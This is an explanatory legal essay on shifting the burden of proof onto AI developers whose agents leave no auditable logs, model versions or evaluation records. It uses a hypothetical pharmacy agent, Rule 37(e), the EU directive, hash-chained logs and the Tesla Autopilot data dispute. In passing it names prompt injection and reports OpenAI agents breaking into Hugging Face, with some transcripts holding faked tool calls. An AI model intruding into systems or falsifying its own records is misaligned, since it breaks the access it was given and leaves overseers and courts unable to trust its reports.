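# Shifting the burden of proof onto AI developers who fail to keep auditable records

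## What does it mean to shift the burden of proof because records are missing?

A missing-records presumption is a rule of evidence in civil lawsuits. Ordinarily the person who sues has to prove the facts, so a gap in the evidence hurts that person's case. Under the presumption, if a party should have made, kept or handed over a record and did not, the court takes as true a fact that the record would have settled, until that party answers it with proof. Florida juries already hear a version of the rule in suits against hospitals with missing patient records, and in 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed one for digital technologies without logs.

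The rule matters for AI because developers, the companies that build AI models and systems, usually hold whatever evidence exists of why a system caused harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, complained that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design, development and operation. They contrasted AI systems with commercial aircraft, whose flight recorders capture several types of data every second. A court would want more than the AI equivalent of flight-recorder data. It would want auditable records, which are complete and trustworthy enough for an outsider to check what an AI system did and how its developer built and tested it.

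### The pharmacy case

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy uses an AI agent to handle repeat orders. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting in other software or in the world, with little step-by-step human direction.) The agent reads a patient's request, looks up the prescription and sends an order to the dispensing system. One day it sends an order with the wrong dose. The patient takes the tablets and suffers a lasting injury.

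She finds a lawyer some months later. By then the developer, which runs the agent on its own servers, has replaced the model version behind it and kept no copy of the old one. The servers have also deleted the action log, as they do for every customer after 30 days. The pharmacy, which is the deployer (the business that uses the system), has the order but nothing that explains it. Nobody outside the developer knows what tests it ran before release.

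There are several possible explanations, some less innocent than others. The agent may have misread a correct prescription, a doctor may have typed the wrong figure, or someone at the pharmacy may have edited the patient's file the week before. The action log would probably have shown which of these happened.

### What the patient has to prove

She can sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found that every US state, with perhaps two exceptions, breaks negligence into four elements. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Causation usually means "but for" causation. Under the test in Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie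 Case for Negligence*, she must show that she would not have been injured if the developer had acted as a reasonable person would. The injury must also be of a general type that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The patient can also sue over a defective product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under it, she has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. American law requires more of her than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a claimant who attacks a product's design has to show a reasonable alternative design, and one who attacks its warnings has to show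 that they were inadequate. The patient might propose that the agent should have asked a pharmacist to confirm any change of dose, but without the old model version she will struggle to show what that would have prevented.

In an ordinary civil case, the standard of proof is modest. Under the State Bar of Arizona's *Revised Arizona Jury Instructions (Civil) 7th* (2015), jurors decide whether the claim is "more probably true than not true". If they cannot decide, the claimant loses.

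### Two burdens

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing on a point if the evidence leaves the court undecided. Both normally start with the person who sues. If the patient has no evidence that the agent altered the dose, the judge can end the case by directing a verdict for the developer before the jury deliberates. If she has some evidence, the jury weighs it, and she still loses if the jurors remain undecided.

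A presumption can shift the burden of production alone or the burden of persuasion as well, and American courts differ on which. Under *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party facing a presumption normally has to produce only enough evidence to rebut it. Michigan has the same rule for civil cases. According to *Presumptions*, a Michigan Courts guide for judges, a party with a presumption on its side avoids a directed verdict, and wins one if the opponent offers no evidence in reply.

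The California Evidence Code (2009) classifies presumptions by purpose. A presumption that exists only to help decide the case at hand shifts the burden of producing evidence, while one that serves a wider public policy shifts the burden of proof itself. A presumption designed to make companies keep records has a purpose beyond the case at hand, so under California's test it would seem to shift the burden of proof.

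The difference could decide the pharmacy case. Suppose the court presumes that the agent altered the dose, and the developer calls an engineer who testifies that the agent copies doses straight from the prescription file. If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, that testimony is probably enough to remove the presumption, and the patient would again have to prove the alteration without a log. If it shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer has to convince the jury that the agent did not alter the dose, with no log to support the engineer's testimony.

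In theory, moving the burden of persuasion changes the result only when the court is undecided. Jurors who are fairly sure that a doctor mistyped the dose will find for the developer whoever carries the burden. But jurors are more likely to be undecided when the main record is missing, so the burden decides the outcome more often in these cases than in most trials.

### From no consequence to automatic defeat

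When evidence is missing, a court may choose to do nothing and let the trial go ahead on whatever evidence remains. Since the patient has the burden of proof, the missing evidence weakens her case.

A court can instead allow an adverse inference, which jurors may, but need not, draw against the party whose evidence is missing. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In Re* (2016), an order on standard jury instructions, contains a typical version, which lets jurors infer that material evidence would have been unfavourable to a party that controlled it and lost, destroyed or concealed it.

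The same order has a separate instruction for a rebuttable presumption. Here the jurors have no such freedom. They should find that the claimant has established the claim, unless the party without the record proves otherwise by the greater weight of the evidence. (The court authorised both wordings for use and expressly gave no opinion on whether they state the law correctly.)

The harshest sanction is for the court to rule against the party at fault without a trial of the disputed facts. The court enters a default judgment if that party is the defendant, or dismisses the case if it is the claimant.

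A recent Florida case shows how much an inference and a presumption differ in practice. An employee found a customer unconscious in a Walgreens checkout lane, and the store's surveillance video was not available at trial. According to the Miami law firm Maderal Byrne (2026), the judge first said that the jury would hear only the inference instruction. After both sides had finished their evidence, the judge gave the burden-shifting instruction, which told jurors to find that Walgreens should have known of a substance on the floor unless Walgreens proved otherwise. The jury awarded $5,547,733. In January 2026 an appeals court threw out the verdict, partly because the judge had wrongly excluded a medical expert and partly because Walgreens had presented its whole defense without knowing that it had the burden of proof on that point.

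The two devices also rest on different reasoning. An adverse inference is a guess that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, because people who destroy evidence usually do so for that reason. That guess is weak when the loss was an accident. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It allows an adverse inference, a presumption or a default judgment only where a party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. The drafting committee, whose note EDRM's *Rule 37* reprints with the rule, reasoned that evidence lost through negligence could have favoured either side. If a careless loss harms the other party, the judge can order milder measures, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing material.

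Florida's burden-shifting instruction requires the judge to find that a party had a duty to keep a record and that its absence hinders the other side's case. It doesn't depend on bad intent or on a guess about what the record contained. The party that had the duty bears the doubt because it could have prevented it. A missing-records presumption for AI would need this same justification, because a developer that deletes every log after 30 days is not hiding anything in particular.

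### Which records, and how they go missing

Three kinds of record are at issue. An action log is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and operations, including its use of other software. A model version is the exact stored weights (the numbers a model learns in training), settings and instructions in use at a given time. An evaluation record documents the methods and results of tests run on a model before or after release.

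Different records provide evidence on different questions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the log as the main evidence in any dispute over an agent, and gives a real example. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao considers the critical question to be whether the software gave him a real chance to check that commitment first, and a court would look for the answer in the log. If the model version was stored, an expert can rerun the request and see whether the error recurs. Evaluation records can help show what the developer knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product cases have long admitted companies' internal safety reports and risk analyses as proof of the hazards those companies knew about or could have foreseen.

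Courts now respond very differently depending on how a record came to be missing. The easiest case is when a party has the record and withholds it. Under CACI's *Party Having Power to Produce Better Evidence* (2003), California jurors may distrust weaker evidence from a party that could have offered stronger evidence. Under the EU directive, which goes further, the court presumes the product defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required it to disclose.

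Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. The classic case is a record destroyed after a dispute arose, which Rule 37(e) addresses. The duty to preserve begins once litigation is reasonably foreseeable.

Routine deletion often falls outside that duty. The federal rules' Advisory Committee observed in its *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f)* that ordinary computer operation destroys information for reasons unconnected with any lawsuit. Rule 37(e) offers no remedy if the information is lost before anyone could foresee a claim. But Judicature's *Rule 37(e)* (2015) points out that a court may conclude a lawsuit was foreseeable if some other law required a party to keep the information and the injured person belongs to the group that law protects.

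A record may also be missing because nobody ever made it. Rule 37(e) does not cover this situation, because it applies only to information that a party has lost. Florida's burden-shifting instruction does cover it, provided the party had a duty to keep the record. A rule that penalizes companies for deleting logs but not for failing to create them gives them a reason to log less.

In the pharmacy case, the action log was deleted on a routine schedule, as, more or less, was the old model version. The developer may still have the evaluation records, or they may never have existed, and the patient cannot tell which.

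### Which fact should the court presume?

A rule that presumes against the developer must specify what the court presumes. If the court presumes a defect, the patient no longer has to show what was wrong with the agent, but she still has to connect the defect to her tablets, and the mistyped prescription may have been the cause. The EU directive addresses this with a separate presumption. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

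If the court instead presumes carelessness, the developer can answer with its test results, if it has them, and the plaintiff must still prove causation. But missing logs are poor evidence about testing, because a developer may test its agent thoroughly and then delete logs after 30 days to save money. Missing evaluation records would be a far better reason to presume carelessness.

The presumption that most closely fits the missing action log is one about causation, that the agent altered a correct dose. In a negligence case she would still have much to prove, since an agent can make an error that no reasonable developer would have prevented. In a European product case the presumption might establish most of what she needs. The directive has courts presume a defect where an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and turning a correct prescription into a wrong one looks like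 an obvious malfunction. It is less clear whether a court would let her base one presumption on another.

The broadest choice is to presume the plaintiff's whole claim, as the Florida wording permits. The developer could then avoid liability only by disproving some part of the claim, without a log or a copy of the model. A presumption the defendant cannot rebut is close to a default judgment, and this one would fall on a company that may have done nothing worse than follow a 30-day deletion schedule. Yao would let missing logs justify "an adverse inference or burden shift" against whoever controlled the logging. Those are very different remedies, and neither phrase specifies which fact it applies to.

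The larger argument for the rule is that it could change what developers do before anyone gets hurt. The pharmacy's developer saved on storage by deleting the log and may also have got rid of damaging evidence. A presumption would make that choice legally riskier. There is some evidence that companies respond to such threats, sometimes excessively. The committee that drafted the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) wrote that litigants were spending too much effort and money on preservation because they feared severe sanctions. Could a missing-records presumption get AI developers to keep the records that would settle a case like the pharmacy's, and how much would that cost?

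## What evidence shows what an AI system did, and who holds it?

To explain the wrong dose in the pharmacy case, an expert would follow the number from the prescription to the order and look for the step where it changed. That requires several kinds of records, which more than one company may hold.

### Following the dose

The expert would start with the instructions. The patient asked for a repeat order, and the developer or the pharmacy wrote a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for how the model should do its job. If the system prompt included an instruction to convert weekly doses into daily ones, the mistake may lie there. Instructions are evidence of what people asked for, but the agent may not have followed them.

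Someone may have edited the prescription after the agent read it, so an expert next needs to find the version the agent read. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a way to track versions, used in a deployment of agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Whenever an agent looked up a company policy, the system recorded the document's identifier, a fingerprint of that version and the time. An expert can use such a record to tell which text the agent retrieved, but not whether the text was correct.

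The best evidence of what the agent did is its tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, such as an order for 50 mg tablets. If the log shows that the agent retrieved a prescription for 5 mg and ordered 50 mg, the doctor did not mistype the dose and nobody at the pharmacy altered it before the agent retrieved it. The result that the software sends back matters too, because the dispensing system might have changed the order after receiving it.

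Permissions show what the agent could do. In the credit deployment, reviewers found that agents' accounts had far wider powers than any single task needed. Similar evidence could help the patient argue that a careful developer would have barred the agent from changing doses at all. A record of human approval can prove that a pharmacist clicked "confirm" at 9:03, but not that the screen displayed the dose or that the pharmacist read it.

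The expert also needs the exact model version and its sampling settings. A language model writes piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability, and the sampling settings control how the software picks among them. With all this, an expert can test how the agent tends to behave, but cannot establish what it did on a particular occasion. The version can be hard to identify because the model a customer requests by name may not be the exact release that answers. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format with separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used. The format requires the name and version of the software around the model but makes both model fields optional, which is a serious gap for a court.

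If the evaluation records show that the agent garbled doses in 2% of trials before release, the patient has good evidence of carelessness, although the trials don't prove that it garbled her dose. Trials with no errors wouldn't prove that the agent got her dose right either, because the developer may never have tested requests like hers.

The pharmacy probably has the prescription file, its edit history and the approvals. The developer controls the log, the system prompt and the test results. If the developer rents its model from another company, that company has the weights. The patient has her tablets and her medical records.

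### Running the agent again

Even if the developer had kept the old model version, rerunning the request might not reproduce the agent's error. Kainan and Hershman observe that the same request can take a different path on the next run.

A rerun can differ from the original run partly because of sampling. The software usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and a small early difference can lead the agent to open another file or ask a question it skipped before. An expert can remove most of the randomness by using the original settings, if someone recorded them. Small differences can remain even then, because servers process requests in batches and the batching can slightly alter the arithmetic.

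The systems and data the agent used will also have changed by the time of the lawsuit. The pharmacy will have updated the patient's file, and the dispensing system may have a new release. If the log contains the original tool results, the expert can feed those to the agent instead of live ones. This works until the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time, because the log has no result for that call.

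An expert would run the request many times and count the errors. If the agent gets this request wrong once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 100 reruns all come out clean is 0.999^100, or about 90%, and even 1,000 reruns would miss the error 37% of the time. A developer that shows a jury 100 clean runs has therefore shown very little about an error that rare. But if doctors mistype doses more often than once in 1,000, the agent's low error rate is a reason to suspect the doctor. Only a record from the day can settle whether the agent made this mistake, because reruns only measure how prone it is to making it.

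### Why a log does not give the cause

Suppose the log survives and records that the agent read 5 mg and ordered 50 mg. That shows where the dose changed, which may be enough in some lawsuits, but it doesn't show why. Someone may have planted an instruction in the patient's file that misled the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The developer's code may have dropped a decimal point while passing on the order, or the model may have made an error. Some logs include the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is also model output and may not match the computation that produced the order.

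A log also records only what happened. If the patient argues that the agent should have asked a pharmacist to confirm the change, no entry can show whether the pharmacist would have caught the error.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), written before language-model agents were common, works through hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. In these scenarios, the defendant cooperates and hands over its documentation, training data and logs. A claimant's expert would need technical documents on the system's design and operation, as well as its inputs, outputs and internal states for the minutes around the accident.

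In one of the accidents, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The expert might find that the stroller was not on the robot's list of detected objects, and that the raw sensor data looked normal, which would rule out jamming. This suggests that the robot didn't detect the stroller. But the stroller's brake was off and nobody was holding it, so it could have rolled into the robot's path. Even if detection failed, the fault might lie with a recent update that made the vision system more likely to discard uncertain detections, with vandals who put misleading stickers on the banner, or with a city contractor that hadn't installed a fix. The defendant might also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

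The drone case is worse for the claimant. If the drone keeps a list of moving obstacles, an expert can check whether the child it hit was on the list and, if so, examine the flight controls. A drone that uses a single model to turn camera images into rotor speeds may have no such list.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims. But their stroller example raises a problem for courts that presume causation when records are missing. If complete records would have left the cause of the accident uncertain, the presumption puts the family in a stronger position than they would have been in with the records. The pharmacy case is easier because the prescription and the order are both text that anyone can read and compare.

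### Making a log hard to alter

A developer facing a lawsuit has a motive to edit its log. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find other data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

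Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version shows the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. The pharmacy log has three entries: the agent receives request number 412, reads a prescription for 5 mg and orders 50 mg. The starting fingerprint is zero, so the first entry gives 412, which leaves a remainder of 24. The second gives 31 × 24 + 5 = 749, which leaves 70. The third gives 31 × 70 + 50 = 2,220, which leaves 86.

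Now suppose that the developer changes the second entry to 50 mg, so that the doctor appears to have prescribed the wrong dose.

| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request received | no. 412 | 24 | no. 412 | 24 |
| 2. Prescription read | 5 mg | 70 | 50 mg | 18 |
| 3. Order sent | 50 mg | 86 | 50 mg | 26 |

The third entry is the same in both logs, yet its fingerprint changes from 86 to 26, because it depends on everything before it. (The toy function would be useless in practice. A prescription for 102 mg has the same fingerprint as one for 5 mg.)

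This exposes the change only if someone outside the company already has the number 86. Otherwise the developer can recalculate the whole chain, and the altered log will look intact. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its logs should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, perhaps the pharmacy.

Even then, the chain protects only the entries recorded in it. If the agent placed a second order by a route that bypassed the logging software, the three entries would still pass the check. If the first entry was false because the software attached the request to the wrong patient, the chain would preserve the mistake. The developer can also still delete the whole log. The pharmacy could then use the number 86 to show that a log had existed, but nobody could recover the doses from that number.

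Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, acknowledge the same limits in their own design. Their system logs each agent session, including prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. When the work is finished, it signs a statement that lists the logs with their fingerprints and names the person accountable. The signature proves that a known signer issued the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the statement is complete or true, and it can't prevent deletion.

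They also want the logs and the signing key kept out of the agent's reach, because a transcript the agent can rewrite is poor evidence of what it did. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, according to Kainan and Hershman.

The paper's design includes a small private version of a missing-records rule. An automatic gate blocks a software change from going live if the signed statement is missing or doesn't match the logs, whatever the reason. This strictness does little harm in software development, where a wrong decision delays a release, but it is much harder to justify when the result is a judgment for damages. The paper describes the components but doesn't report how they perform in use.

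### Records that nobody can connect

In practice, the credit deployment's main problem with records was linking them to individual applicants, rather than tampering. Engineers could use the logs of the agents' tool calls for debugging, but auditors who started from an applicant's case number couldn't reliably find the calls behind that applicant's result. This was also a legal problem, because American lenders have to give specific reasons when they turn someone down.

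Guda and colleagues made every tool call carry the case number, so internal auditors could then reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. The team had to modify and retest every existing tool, which suggests that logging is far easier to build in at the start than to add after an accident. All of this comes from the team's own account, because the institution's records are confidential.

The paper also contains a proof about an automatic check on the finished record. The check marks a case as complete exactly when the record meets five conditions, including that every step carries the case number and that the agent used only permitted tools. Numbering the entries exposes any that go missing from the middle. But the proof assumes that every tool call passes through the logging gate and that nobody can rewrite the log. A call that bypasses the gate leaves no gap in the numbering, so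 the check can approve a case that broke the rules. Guda and colleagues call this the main way the guarantee fails in practice.

A complete record can also describe a bad decision. In the paper's words, the check establishes "reconstructability, not substantive correctness". In the same deployment, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The agents kept applying the old policy because nobody had yet approved the new version for their use. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

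### How companies resist handing records over

Good records help the patient only if she can get them. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, but the demands must be proportionate to the needs of the case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, examines how companies and governments resist requests for evidence about automated systems, and sorts their arguments into two groups.

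One type of argument against disclosure is that the other side does not need the evidence. In the California case *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a criminal defendant asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The court refused, partly because published descriptions and validation studies were available. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion about the same program's code, noting that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting the program. The defence could also point to a similar program whose published descriptions had not revealed a choice in its source code, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

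Organizations can also argue that evidence about their software isn't needed because the software didn't decide anything. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a dispute over a refused visa, the government described its Chinook software as a tool for displaying applicants' information to immigration officers. The court did not order disclosure of the officers' working notes, which it considered irrelevant. The Chinook spreadsheets no longer existed because the department deleted them every day. UnitedHealth argued that its nH predict model only guided decisions about patients' care. This argument was less successful, and a claim for breach of contract went ahead because the insurer's policies promised that physicians would decide.

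The other family concerns the cost or harm of disclosure, whatever the claimant needs. Companies appeal to trade secrets, the privacy of other users or the size of the task. Meta said it withheld details of the training data for its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons". In *The New York Times Co. v. Microsoft Corp.*, a copyright case, OpenAI cited privacy in resisting a demand for users' outputs, but it let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. Partway through, the programs and search results on one of them disappeared. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the lawyers had used the machine. The *Times* said it had already spent more than 150 hours on the search.

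Together the two families produce what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". The court would not order the developer to hand over the log until the patient gave some reason to think that the agent had changed her dose, and the log is where she would find that reason. They also list seven things that the company usually has and the claimant lacks: the model, its data, its documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power and the technical infrastructure to run tests. When full disclosure would expose something sensitive, they suggest that courts accept substitutes, such as supervised testing in place of source code.

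The study shows that these arguments sometimes succeed, but not how often, because it discusses selected cases. Several of these cases come from criminal, immigration or copyright law, where the rules and stakes differ from those in an injury claim. But the pharmacy's developer could make the same arguments, which limits what a missing-records presumption could do alone. If the developer kept every log but persuaded the judge that the patient didn't need them, no records would be missing. The presumption would therefore help her only alongside a court order to disclose the logs.

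### The Tesla crash data

One lawsuit shows how much can depend on a single record, and how easily a claimant can fail to get it. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

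The dispute was over a "collision snapshot", the data on what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui used court records and interviews to reconstruct what happened to it in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Right after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, which confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database too, though Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

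About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Whether he had switched it on mattered because doing so could start automatic updates and put the snapshot at risk.

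For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data, and by 2024 they were preparing for trial without it. That summer their lawyers recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and sought help from a hacker called greentheonly online, who takes data from wrecked Teslas as a hobby. In October he opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

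He used the data to make a video for the jury. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the place where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. The snapshot established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame. Both sides welcomed the video. Tesla's lawyer argued that it showed how much time McGee would have had if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

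In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), has entries up to that date and lists the appeal as pending.

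It is unclear how much the missing data affected the award. When Tesla asked for a new trial, it called the dispute over the data "irrelevant", but an unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it had probably influenced the verdict significantly. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

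That finding would have mattered much more if the hacker had failed. Without proof of intent, the plaintiffs could not have obtained an adverse inference or a presumption under Rule 37(e), and they would probably have gone to trial with nothing to replace the snapshot. They got access to it because the police had kept the damaged computer for five years. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. The patient in the pharmacy case has no device to search, because the agent ran on the developer's servers, and the log the developer deleted may have been the only copy.

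## How have courts treated parties who destroy evidence?

Three centuries before the Tesla case, English courts presumed facts against people who withheld evidence. The Court of King's Bench decided *Armory v Delamirie* in July 1722. A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and told his master that it came to three halfpence. The master offered the boy that sum. When the boy refused and asked for the jewel back, the apprentice returned the empty socket.

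The boy sued for the jewel's value but couldn't prove it without the jewel. Several jewellers testified to what a jewel of the best quality that fitted the socket would be worth. Chief Justice Pratt told the jurors to make the strongest presumption against the goldsmith and award that amount, unless he produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality. The jurors followed his instruction.

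The presumption settled only the jewel's value, and the boy still had to prove that the shop had taken his stones. The jurors could presume a stone of the finest quality, but not one too large for the socket. The goldsmith could also have ended the presumption at any time by producing the jewel. A developer that has deleted its only log cannot produce it, so a presumption is harsher for the developer than it was for the goldsmith.

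A modern summary of *Armory v Delamirie* connects the ruling with the maxim *omnia praesumuntur contra spoliatorem*, meaning that a court presumes everything against a wrongdoer who destroys evidence. English lawyers still rely on the case. In *Strange but true*, Regan (2015) noted that several significant decisions had recently referred to it, and thought it relevant whenever a party had "lost" revealing evidence.

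*The Ophelia* concerned papers that really had been destroyed. In October 1914 the British warship HMS Meteor brought the German hospital ship Ophelia into Yarmouth. According to a press report of the hearing, *The German Hospital Ship Ophelia*, the Crown suspected her of scouting and argued that her movements were too suspicious for her to keep the immunity from capture that the Hague Convention gave hospital ships. Her papers might have settled the matter, but her officers had destroyed some of them.

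The Privy Council heard the final appeal in 1916 and upheld the capture. It reasoned that a person who deliberately destroys an important document faces the strongest possible presumption that the document would have counted against him. If he shows that he didn't mean to destroy evidence, he escapes the presumption but loses any support the document would have given him. That is a mild penalty for a party without the burden of proof. The pharmacy's developer doesn't need support from its log if the patient can't make a case without the log.

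### Two reasons for presuming the worst

Courts may justify these presumptions by reasoning that the missing evidence was probably unfavourable to the party who destroyed it, or that a wrongdoer should not benefit from a gap in the evidence that he created.

Whether missing evidence was probably damaging depends on why it disappeared. Suppose there are 1,000 logs, of which 500 would damage the developer and 500 would not. If the developer deliberately deletes 40% of the damaging logs and loses 2% of the harmless ones, 200 damaging logs and 10 harmless ones will be missing, so the chance that a missing log was damaging is about 95%. If a 30-day schedule deletes all 1,000 logs instead, the chance is 50%.

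Even deliberate destruction of evidence can have an innocent motive. For example, a naval officer facing capture has good reason to throw his signal codes overboard, even if a court might later want them as evidence.

The argument about profit requires someone to have done wrong, but it doesn't depend on such odds. It best explains Pratt's direction to the jury, because the apprentice's trick suggests that the stones were worth more than three halfpence, but hardly that they were the finest available. The goldsmith's shop had created the doubt about their value, so the jurors resolved it in the boy's favor.

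If a flood destroys a careful company's servers, the loss doesn't suggest that the logs were damaging, and the company isn't at fault, so neither argument for a presumption against it applies. If a company carelessly deletes a log it should have kept, the deletion is little evidence of what the log contained, but the company is at fault and its opponent is not. A presumption against the company could then help the opponent more than the log would have, while doing nothing could leave her worse off than if the log had survived. No rule can put her exactly where the log would have put her, because nobody knows what it contained.

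### The American dispute over carelessness

American judges disagreed for years about how to treat parties who lost evidence through carelessness. *My Dog Ate My Email* (2009) reported that some federal courts required bad faith or intent before telling jurors they could view missing evidence as unfavourable to the party that lost it, while others required only negligence. Judicature counted four federal appeals courts that had accepted negligence in at least some circumstances, and a fifth that had done so at least once.

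The best-known decision came from the federal appeals court that covers New York. Two companies, Residential Funding and DeGeorge, were suing each other for breach of contract over events in late 1998. Residential Funding agreed to recover its emails from back-up tapes and hired a specialist firm to do it. Less than two weeks before jury selection, Residential Funding produced some emails but none from the critical months of October to December 1998. It handed over the tapes three days before the trial was due to begin. Within four days, DeGeorge's own specialist found 950,000 emails on the November and December tapes.

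DeGeorge asked the trial judge to instruct the jurors to presume that the missing emails would have disproved Residential Funding's case. The judge refused because she found neither bad faith nor gross negligence, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million.

In *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp*, Judge Cabranes (2002) held that ordinary negligence could be enough for sanctions, because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". He quoted an earlier opinion that a party deprived of evidence suffers much the same harm whether its opponent was wilful or careless. The appeals court sent the question of sanctions back for a new hearing.

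To get the instruction, DeGeorge had to show at least negligence and offer some evidence that the emails would have helped its case. Under Cabranes's opinion, proof of bad faith could serve as that evidence by itself, and proof of gross negligence sometimes could. A party that proved only ordinary negligence would need other evidence, perhaps testimony about what the missing documents contained.

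DeGeorge's specialist printed about 4,000 of the emails during the trial. Thirty were relevant, and none appeared to damage Residential Funding's case. These emails were a small part of what the tapes held, but they illustrate the danger of telling jurors to presume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it.

The committee that drafted the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) rejected *Residential Funding* by name. In its note, reprinted by EDRM, the committee reasoned that evidence lost through negligence, or even gross negligence, could have favoured either side. This is a good answer to the argument that lost evidence would probably have hurt the party that lost it, but it doesn't really answer Judge Cabranes, who had put the risk on the careless party without claiming to know what the emails said.

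Judicature points out that the new rule does not change the law on physical evidence. A federal court in New York might therefore still allow an adverse inference against a pharmacy that carelessly shredded a paper prescription, but not against one that carelessly deleted the electronic copy. The committee was concerned about the volume of electronic data.

### How Rule 37(e) works

The patient would need to satisfy several conditions to get any remedy under the rule.

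She must show that the developer had a duty to preserve the log. The rule does not create that duty, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains. Courts instead apply the older common-law duty, which begins when litigation is reasonably foreseeable, and that can be well before anyone sues. Bush (2026) writes in *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* that the duty can begin when a company becomes aware, or should become aware, of a potential claim. If the pharmacy had told the developer on day 10 that a patient was in hospital after taking the wrong dose, the developer would probably have had to exempt her log from the 30-day deletion.

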